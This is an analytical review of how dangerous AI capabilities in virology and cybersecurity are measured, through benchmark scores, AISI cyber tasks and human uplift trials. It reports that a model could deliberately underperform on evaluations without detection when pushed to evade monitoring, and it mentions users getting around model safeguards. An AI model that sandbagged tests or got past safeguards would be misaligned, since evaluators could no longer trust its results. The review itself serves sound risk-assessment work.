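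### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biological question set is the VCT, which SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions, some with images, focus on diagnosing failed experiments. The test leaves out openly hazardous material and concentrates on methods with both legitimate and harmful uses. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about risk than earlier sets, some of which resemble science quizzes. In one earlier set, test writers planted errors in published protocols for the model to find, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

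To set a human baseline, the researchers gave virologists questions in their own sub-fields. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, none of the virologists had helped write or review the questions they received. They could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. Because each virologist answered a different set of questions, the fairest comparison is to score the model against each virologist on that person's set. METR reports that, by this measure, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists in early 2025. AI Frontiers places o3 at the 95th percentile and the older GPT-4o ahead of 53%.

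GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's tests in April 2026, beating every specialist who had taken the VCT. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten them all. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 54% for that model. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 57.8% for Astra, the highest score SecureBio had observed, and 57.7% on a revised version of the test.

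Models that anyone can download are also well above the human baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 of them on the 107 questions in the revised test that need no images. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. GLM-5.2's score isn't directly comparable with Astra's, which includes the image questions and leaves out any that Astra refused to answer.

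### When a test stops ruling anything out

A test saturates when scores get so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between models. The VCT has not reached that point, since even Astra gets more than 40% of the questions wrong. But a comparison with human experts can saturate much sooner, because once a model has beaten every specialist, a better model can't do any better on that measure.

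Companies often use expert performance as a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that if a novice using the model still performs well below expert level on important tasks, the obstacle that normally stops novices is probably still in place. A model that scores below experts on its own gives similar reassurance. When every leading model scores above experts, the threshold gives the same result for all of them, and that result is hard to interpret. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence of little added risk but a high one is highly ambiguous, because test questions leave out so much of the real task. METR concludes that in 2025 many benchmarks stopped being able to clearly rule out dangerous capabilities. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, and notes that a benchmark loses much of its value if models beat the experts within months.

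OpenAI's recent biology tests show how a company responds when a model exceeds a test's threshold. One test has 156 questions about faults in unpublished laboratory procedures, and its threshold is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 48.4%, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test. It has introduced tasks to look for more advanced abilities, in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments. These tasks have no ready-made standard based on human experts, so OpenAI set provisional thresholds using internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside specialists and, in one case, a statistical baseline. On a task about how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The new tests can again place a model below the threshold, but OpenAI says that setting their thresholds is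 difficult.

Replacing a whole test may not always be necessary. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but a group of difficult ones still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. An average over all questions would partly hide those gains.

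### Cyber tasks by length and skill

AISI measures progress in hacking partly by the length of the tasks that models can finish unaided. For each task, it measures or estimates how long a human expert would take. It then calculates a "time horizon", the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year. Its November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals,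 found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

AISI can no longer measure the best models' time horizons precisely. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit on how many tokens (pieces of text) it could use. More capable models have appeared since.

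The institute also sorts tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses 70 tasks at four levels.

| Level | Typical cybersecurity experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background but limited experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
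| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by the time of the UK AISI trends report in 2025. At expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4, the previous OpenAI model, succeeded 52.4% of the time. All the leading models had been solving every basic task since at least February 2026.

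These labels add a person to a capability-based evaluation only as a unit of measurement. "Expert level" means that an expert could solve the task without the model, which doesn't establish who could solve it with the model. A model with expert-level scores therefore doesn't necessarily turn a beginner into an expert. The beginner would still have to choose suitable tasks, give the model what it needs and combine the results into an attack. A professional with ten years' experience also knows much that separate exercises don't test, such as which targets are worth attacking.

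AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can combine many steps on its own. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one range, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. The ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and they have no active defenders or penalties for setting off alerts.

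### The user implied by the test settings

Every score depends on how much the evaluator spends, which tools the model has and how many attempts it gets. Each of these elicitation choices implies something about the user, so a capability-based evaluation always measures what some kind of user could get from the model, even if the evaluator had no particular user in mind.

An older example shows how much tools can matter. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaw. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that when other researchers built better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% result was about right for an attacker who used the model with basic tools, but much too low for one who could build better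 tools.

Spending limits have a similar effect. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons, so that it can compare models over time. It says this limit understates what the models can do. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker in the lowest of Zhang's financial tiers, with less than $1,000, could pay for about eleven. The smaller limit therefore represents an attacker who gives up unusually early, and even an amateur could easily afford the larger one.

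Extra attempts help only users who can recognise a success. Reflection AI gave its Beam model three attempts at each of ten computational design problems in biology, and software checked the answers automatically. Beam succeeded in 82% of completed attempts but solved every problem at least once. Someone planning laboratory work might have three plausible designs and be unable to tell which was right without testing them. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, so a score that counts the best of several attempts is more realistic in cybersecurity than in laboratory work.

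A model's score also depends on how evaluators count refusals. On OpenAI's troubleshooting test, Astra scored 48.4% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 63.5% after an adjustment for them. The lower score is closer to what a user would get by asking directly and accepting refusals, and the higher score is closer to what a user might get by getting around them. Evaluators often go further and test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developer has trained not to refuse.

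Readers can work out the implied user only if companies publish these settings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports and found that all of them covered certain items poorly, including a detailed list of elicitation conditions.

### Whether evaluators can match real attackers

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring about misuse only if the evaluators are better than attackers at drawing them out. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, who lack resources and expertise. Evaluators may also have helpful-only versions of the model and the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. But they might not outdo a state, which can employ many specialists and whose abilities are hard for outsiders to estimate because the relevant information is secret.

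Evaluators' advantage over amateurs can shrink after a model's release. A company may have only a few weeks to test the model, while thousands of users can spend months finding and sharing better methods. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests allowing a margin for improved techniques, or treating results as valid for only a limited time. Evaluators also lose most of the advantage of their special access when a developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then retrain the model too.

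One reply is that states need the model less, since they can already do most of what it offers. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for systems that do not greatly exceed human abilities, but not for systems that offer something new or make attacks much cheaper. In cybersecurity, the reply has weakened since 2024. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software during Irregular's tests. Even a well-staffed agency would gain from doing that faster and on a larger scale.

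### What a score can support

Capability scores are most useful as an early warning because they can show an ability growing before anyone has misused it. AISI found that the best downloadable models in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A worrying result on a closed model can therefore give defenders a few months to prepare before downloadable models, which lack enforceable safeguards, reach a similar ability.

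A low score can support a claim that the model cannot help with some harm, provided the tested skill is necessary for that harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that experts may identify the wrong obstacle, and that an attacker might combine two models with different weaknesses. The evaluators must also have tried at least as hard as the relevant attackers would. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI, which also drew on its own tests, concluded that the model met its Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. If a model did this in a real evaluation, a low score would be very weak evidence that it lacked the tested skill.

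A high score can overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of flaws from its training data inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled another from the same software and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than Sol.

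Even a high score that accurately reflects a model's ability does not show that a person would succeed with its help. In 2025, o3 outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT, but a laboratory trial that summer found no significant effect of AI access on novices' overall success. Ho and Berg describe two obstacles that written tests largely miss: the need for physical skill acquired only through practice, and the need for a well-equipped laboratory. They suspect that sceptics overstate the first, because virologists don't seem to rank it far above other difficulties.

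### Why the gap is narrower in cybersecurity

A test of the model alone comes much closer to measuring the potential harm in a cyberattack, because the model can run commands, read the error messages, correct its mistakes and try again, using the same kinds of tools as a human intruder. When the model can complete every step of the attack, this test gives nearly the same result as an actor-based evaluation, at least for anyone who can pay to run the model.

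Some tests now come close to the real activity. FrontierCyber uses current products, and Astra's successes included exploiting an unreported flaw to run its own code on a widely used database system. Evaluators do not have to estimate how that result would carry over to real software. By contrast, a correct answer on the VCT is several physical steps away from any effect in the world.

Some of the gap remains even in cybersecurity. Irregular had switched off a layer of browser protection before Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser, so a complete attack would have required a second flaw. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but succeeded in only 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, almost the same as Sol. An attacker who has to stay hidden from an alert security team may therefore still need skills that the model lacks. Someone also has to choose the victim and, in a crime for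 profit, collect the money without getting caught.

The gap in biology could narrow if machines did more of the laboratory work. SecureBio already tests whether models can write working code for a laboratory robot, as part of a set of agent tasks on which GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human specialist. But the user would still need the robot, the materials and somewhere to use them.

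## Randomised trials with novices

A human uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it, which tests of the model alone don't measure. Most trials so far have recruited novices, partly because experts are harder to find. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks. All had internet access, and half also had that year's leading AI models.

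### How the trial worked

A trial's result describes the kind of people it recruited. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston for novices, defined as adults with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory techniques. People who knew some biology from books could still take part. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The 127 who took a non-verbal reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with a population average of 100.

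The researchers then randomly chose which participants got the models. If participants had chosen for themselves, the most enthusiastic might have picked the models, and the researchers could have mistaken the effect of their enthusiasm for uplift. Randomly assigned groups can still differ. In this trial, twelve people in the model group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the internet group. But such differences arise only by chance, which statistical tests can account for.

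The internet group was the control. Its members could read websites, scientific papers and forums and watch videos, but they could not post questions or message anyone. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The model group had the same internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the assignment, so the groups did not differ in training.

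Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could attempt a task as many times as they liked.

A trial's endpoint is the outcome by which researchers judge it. They register it beforehand so that they cannot later pick the most striking result. Hong and colleagues' primary endpoint was success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together these model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the trial used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended, but did so without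 knowing who had used a model, so it could not have chosen the change to favour either group.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Power depends on the number of participants and on how often each group succeeds. The researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. On that assumption, about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power.

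### What the participants achieved

Far fewer people succeeded at all three core tasks: four of the 77 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the nine successes in the model group about 76% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only when P is below 0.05.

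The success rates for single tasks in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial. The ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, and the 95% interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | P value |
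|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but no single difference was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and the model group succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the cell culture gap was wider and significant, with 80% of the model group succeeding against 63% of the other group (P = 0.025).

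This is the trial's best evidence that models helped someone finish a task, but it is weaker than it looks from the P value. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so at least one was more likely to look significant by chance. The people who kept attending may also have differed between the groups in ways that the original random assignment could not control for.

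The models appear more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical analysis of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96% that models helped, depending on the task.

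With so few completions to analyse, the researchers also pooled all five tasks, a step they decided on after seeing the results. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from a loose assumption about how large the effect could be and updates it with the data. The method uses results on each task to refine the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in participants' skill. The researchers estimated that models multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that models help at all at about 86%.

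For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The ratio from the raw counts was 0.79. The pooled estimate is higher because it draws on results from tasks on which the model group did better, including the warm-up. It is more informative than the raw ratio if help with one laboratory task predicts help with another. This is plausible, but nine completions are too few to confirm it.

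### What nine completions can rule out

The results rule out the gain of 21.6 percentage points that the researchers had assumed when planning the trial. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The Bayesian estimate also makes it unlikely that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by more than about 2.6.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. There were nine completions in all, and the result would have been significant only if at least eight came from the model group. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. For a tripling of the odds, to about 17%, the chance was 73%, well below the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people per group,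 more than four times as many as took part, to have even a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

Whether a doubling would matter depends on the other factors that determine the risk, such as how many novices would try. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most beginners competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but weak evidence on whether the models helped a few more beginners become competent.

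### A pilot that chose description over power

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, doubt that such studies should aim for statistical power. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. Everyone attempted a common procedure that takes about three days and uses no hazardous materials. The outcome was whether an instrument detected the intended product.

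On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without. With four successes among ten people, a gap at least this large in the model group's favour would arise by chance about 26% of the time. Everyone who failed could try again. The paper gives final totals of four with the model and three without, but its account of the second attempts adds up to only two without. Experts gave hints to participants who got stuck, so the totals do not show what novices could do unaided.

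Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for a conventional significance test to make sense. They would rather specify a threat model, record what happens at every stage and look for how a model helps. In their early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A completion rate would not reveal this mistake, or that a later version seemed to stop making it.

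But describing what participants did cannot by itself show that the model changed the outcome, because people without the model also succeed and fail for many reasons. Hong and colleagues recorded each step, which suggests that a large trial can provide both this description and evidence of the model's effect.

The two laboratory studies also had opposite problems with difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that people without AI could mostly complete their procedure, which left little room for a model to help. Hong and colleagues' core tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished them, with or without a model. Uplift is easiest to detect with a task that few people can complete unaided but many could complete with good advice. Researchers can only find such a task by testing possible tasks on novices first. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making an ordinary procedure harder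 instead, for example by limiting the time or mislabelling samples.

### Larger effects on written and computer-based tasks

Novices have gained much more from models when the task involved no physical work. UK AISI had non-experts write protocols for a virology procedure, some with models and others with only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute grades protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It has also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scale reflects what works. The comparison still measures the quality of the written protocols, which does not show that the people who wrote them could carry them out.

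Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is less than 4.7 times the success rate. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 34% of the group with models would have done so, a ratio of 3.4. If 50% of the internet group had, about 82% of the group with models would have, a ratio of 1.6. The 4.7 is therefore not directly comparable with the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates.

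The same caution applies to the result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study gave questions and computing tasks from eight biology benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants had between 90 minutes and 13 hours per task, and those in the model condition could consult several leading models. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but the interval it gives, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high.

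The study was only partly randomised. Ten people without science backgrounds took most of the written tests, using models on alternate tasks. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, each worked either with or without models, usually on a single coding task. Alternation lets researchers compare each person's results with and without models, so differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison. However, ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general, even if they answer many questions.

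The gains varied widely between tests. Access to models raised accuracy from 5.1% to 27.7% on the VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, from 10.4% to 41.3% on a similar test about human pathogens, and from 16.7% to 77.8% on one coding task. Models did not help on the longest task, a virology design problem, where people without them scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper. If so, much of the benefit on the other tests came from help with finding information, which mattered less when everyone had the right source. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the task is not a clean test of that explanation.

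Novices with models outscored specialists on three of the four tests with specialist scores. On the VCT, for example, they beat the specialists' average of about 22%. But the specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of the comparable tests. The result shows how much a novice can do with a model and plenty of time, but the specialists might also have scored higher with more time.

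The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. A few participants found some of its questions in full online, which may have raised their scores.

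Even when no laboratory skill is involved, then, a capability score can overstate what a novice gets from a model.

### How well a novice stands in for an attacker

Hong and colleagues' participants would be unusual attackers. They worked alone and had little relevant skill, which fits the lowest tiers for knowledge and organisation, but they had a fully equipped laboratory and free supplies, which a lone beginner would rarely have. The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, and it split a long project into separate and partly simplified tasks. Passing all of them would not show that someone could set up a laboratory or complete the whole project.

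In other respects the participants had fewer advantages than an attacker might. They could not study the tasks between sessions, ask a knowledgeable friend or pay for help. They had 156 hours in the laboratory, far fewer than a patient person could put in over a year. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, but had no cause to pursue, and 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. A committed attacker might persist for longer, but their motive would not make them more skilled at laboratory work.

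Most of these conditions applied equally to both groups, so their effect on how many people succeed is more obvious than their effect on uplift. They would distort the estimate of uplift only if changing them helped one group more than the other. For example, more time might have let the model group turn its lead on the early steps into completed tasks, or it might just as easily have let the internet group catch up. A longer trial could show which of these would happen.

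The average participant may also be the wrong person to study, because real attackers would not be a random sample of beginners, and the few who came close to success would probably be unusually able. In cell culture, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of succeeding. Hong and colleagues found no sign that models helped higher scorers more than others, but they could check this for only one task. A trial large enough to measure the average effect can be far too small to measure the effect on the most talented 1%, and it leaves out anyone who already has training.

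Safeguards also make a difference. Hong and colleagues removed the classifiers, so their result applies to an attacker who has already found a way past them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models indicated no difficulty getting around safeguards. This is weak evidence about how a model would respond to someone who openly sought a weapon, because the figure includes everyone who did not mention a difficulty in their written comments, and the tasks were test questions rather than plans for an attack.

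Even a large effect on novices would not increase risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

### Keeping up with new models

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to one of its senior authors (METR, 2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Participants received new models as companies released them, but GPT-5 did not come out until August, when most sessions were over. All the models in the trial are now several generations old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

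Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but no comparable laboratory results for novices using 2026 models appear to have been published. Until they are, the evidence on physical work comes from mid-2025 models, while companies rely on capability scores for current ones. The 2025 trial will at least make the next one easier to design. Researchers had disagreed about how well novices could do with the internet alone, and can now use the measured success rates to calculate how many participants they need.

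METR's account proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests that companies apply to every model. The trials would show whether models that score high on the quick tests still give novices little practical help. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants have been recruited. Recruiting skilled staff to run the trials is a harder problem than the cost.

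The proposal depends on companies being able to act on late results. If a trial shows that a model helps novices more than expected, a company can tighten its safeguards only if it still controls access to the model, which it does not once it has published the weights. Even with that control, it will have accepted a higher risk for a few months.

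## Trials and red-team exercises with experts

Trials with novices exclude people with scientific training. Studies of trained people have mostly been smaller, and their "experts" range from members of a team with one biologist to leading specialists. Nearly all of these studies stop at a written plan or protocol.

### Two studies from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which twelve three-person teams played non-state attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with experience of language models. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, in which the attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other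 two also had one of two language models from summer 2023. RAND assigned access at random and gave the teams seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

Four biologists and four security specialists graded the plans on a nine-point scale. The final "viability" score was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational feasibility (the square root of their product), which lowers the score of a plan that is strong on only one side. For example, one team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

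Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.64). With only twelve teams, the exercise could have missed a moderate benefit. The published statistics imply a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. No plan came close to the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had access to a model. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with model access. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of all fifteen. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. That score is somewhat inflated because the plan didn't go through the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores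 by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues also attribute the score more to the team's careful reading of published papers than to its use of the model.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the result applies to 2023 models with their safeguards on. A year later, other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), were much more worried. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Both papers could be right, since the later one covered newer models and argued from examples of what those models could do.

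OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 100 people working individually. Fifty were experts with a doctorate and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone attempted five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. The graders did not know who had used the model.

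GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The company adds that a difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, so a finding can depend heavily on whether researchers choose a single endpoint beforehand.

The experts' measured gain was more than three times the students', but the gap of 0.63 points mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of removing safeguards, and the two effects cannot be separated in this trial. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had expected, and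 the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

### Anthropic's trials with PhD-level scientists

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had run a trial in 2024, but with a much older model. Anthropic has since reported several more trials in its system cards, which are documents companies publish about new models.

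In its main test, biologists with doctorates write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure, some with the model and others with only the internet. Graders award points and count "critical failures", of 18 possible kinds, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

People using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group. Anthropic had registered beforehand that an uplift of more than 2 would be an important signal. The group with the model averaged 0.668, which implies about 0.34 for the controls, so an average just 0.01 higher would have brought the uplift to about 2. With ten people in one group and eleven in the other, a difference that small is meaningless. In the next model's system card, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 average as 0.61, which would reduce the uplift to about 1.8 if the controls' score stayed the same.

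| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Time allowed | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | not stated | 4.0 |

Users of Opus 4.6 did worse than users of Opus 4.5, although Anthropic considered the newer model stronger at biology. The extra day may explain part of this, and so may chance, since each group had only ten people. Small trials like these can show a large difference between having a model and not having one, but they are unreliable for ranking successive models.

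Anthropic reports that the biologists with access to Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six controls. Anthropic shows the average scores only in a chart, but a mid-2026 review of research on biological uplift gives them as 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, a ratio of about 1.7.

These ratios compare points rather than chances of success. Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The model therefore produced no uplift when measured by complete protocols. That measure may be too strict, because someone working in a laboratory could find and correct a fault, which the participants had no chance to do. It may also be too lenient, because even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

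The number of critical failures that should cause concern is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic first set the threshold at an average of fewer than 4.5 per protocol, or 25% of the 18 possible failures, and lowered it to 1.8, or 10%, when it tested Opus 4.6. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, about 0.6% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 4.5, compared with about 15% at an average of 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but is far from the new one.

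The last row of the table shows the model working alone, a condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding to every uplift trial. The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, though five runs are too few for a firm conclusion. On this task, testing the model alone would have given much the same result as the trial. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, novices often did worse than the models they were using.

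Anthropic has also tested whether models help trained people with less familiar problems. It split twenty molecular biologists with doctorates into groups with and without the model, and gave them up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Anthropic reports that the group with the model scored about twice as high, but that graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Groups using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly.

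### Specialists, generalists and mixed teams

In June 2026 Anthropic reported three further exercises with Claude Mythos 5. In the first, chemists with doctorates worked on a chemical threat scenario, seven with the model and three with only the internet. The company found significant uplift over the controls. It described the controls as "non-expert", although other trials count similar people with doctorates as experts.

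The second exercise used five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Such a team resembles a real group more closely than a lone scientist does. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams had the model, so the uplift figures are the participants' own impressions rather than a comparison with teams that lacked it.

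The third was a defensive exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

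That suggestion matters because, if it is right, many more people could do specialist work. But six teams are too few to establish it. If specialist knowledge made no difference and luck alone decided the ranking, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result is consistent with Anthropic's reading, but also with a modest specialist advantage hidden by bad luck. No team worked without the model, so the trial didn't measure how large the specialists' unaided advantage was.

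### How red-teaming differs from a trial

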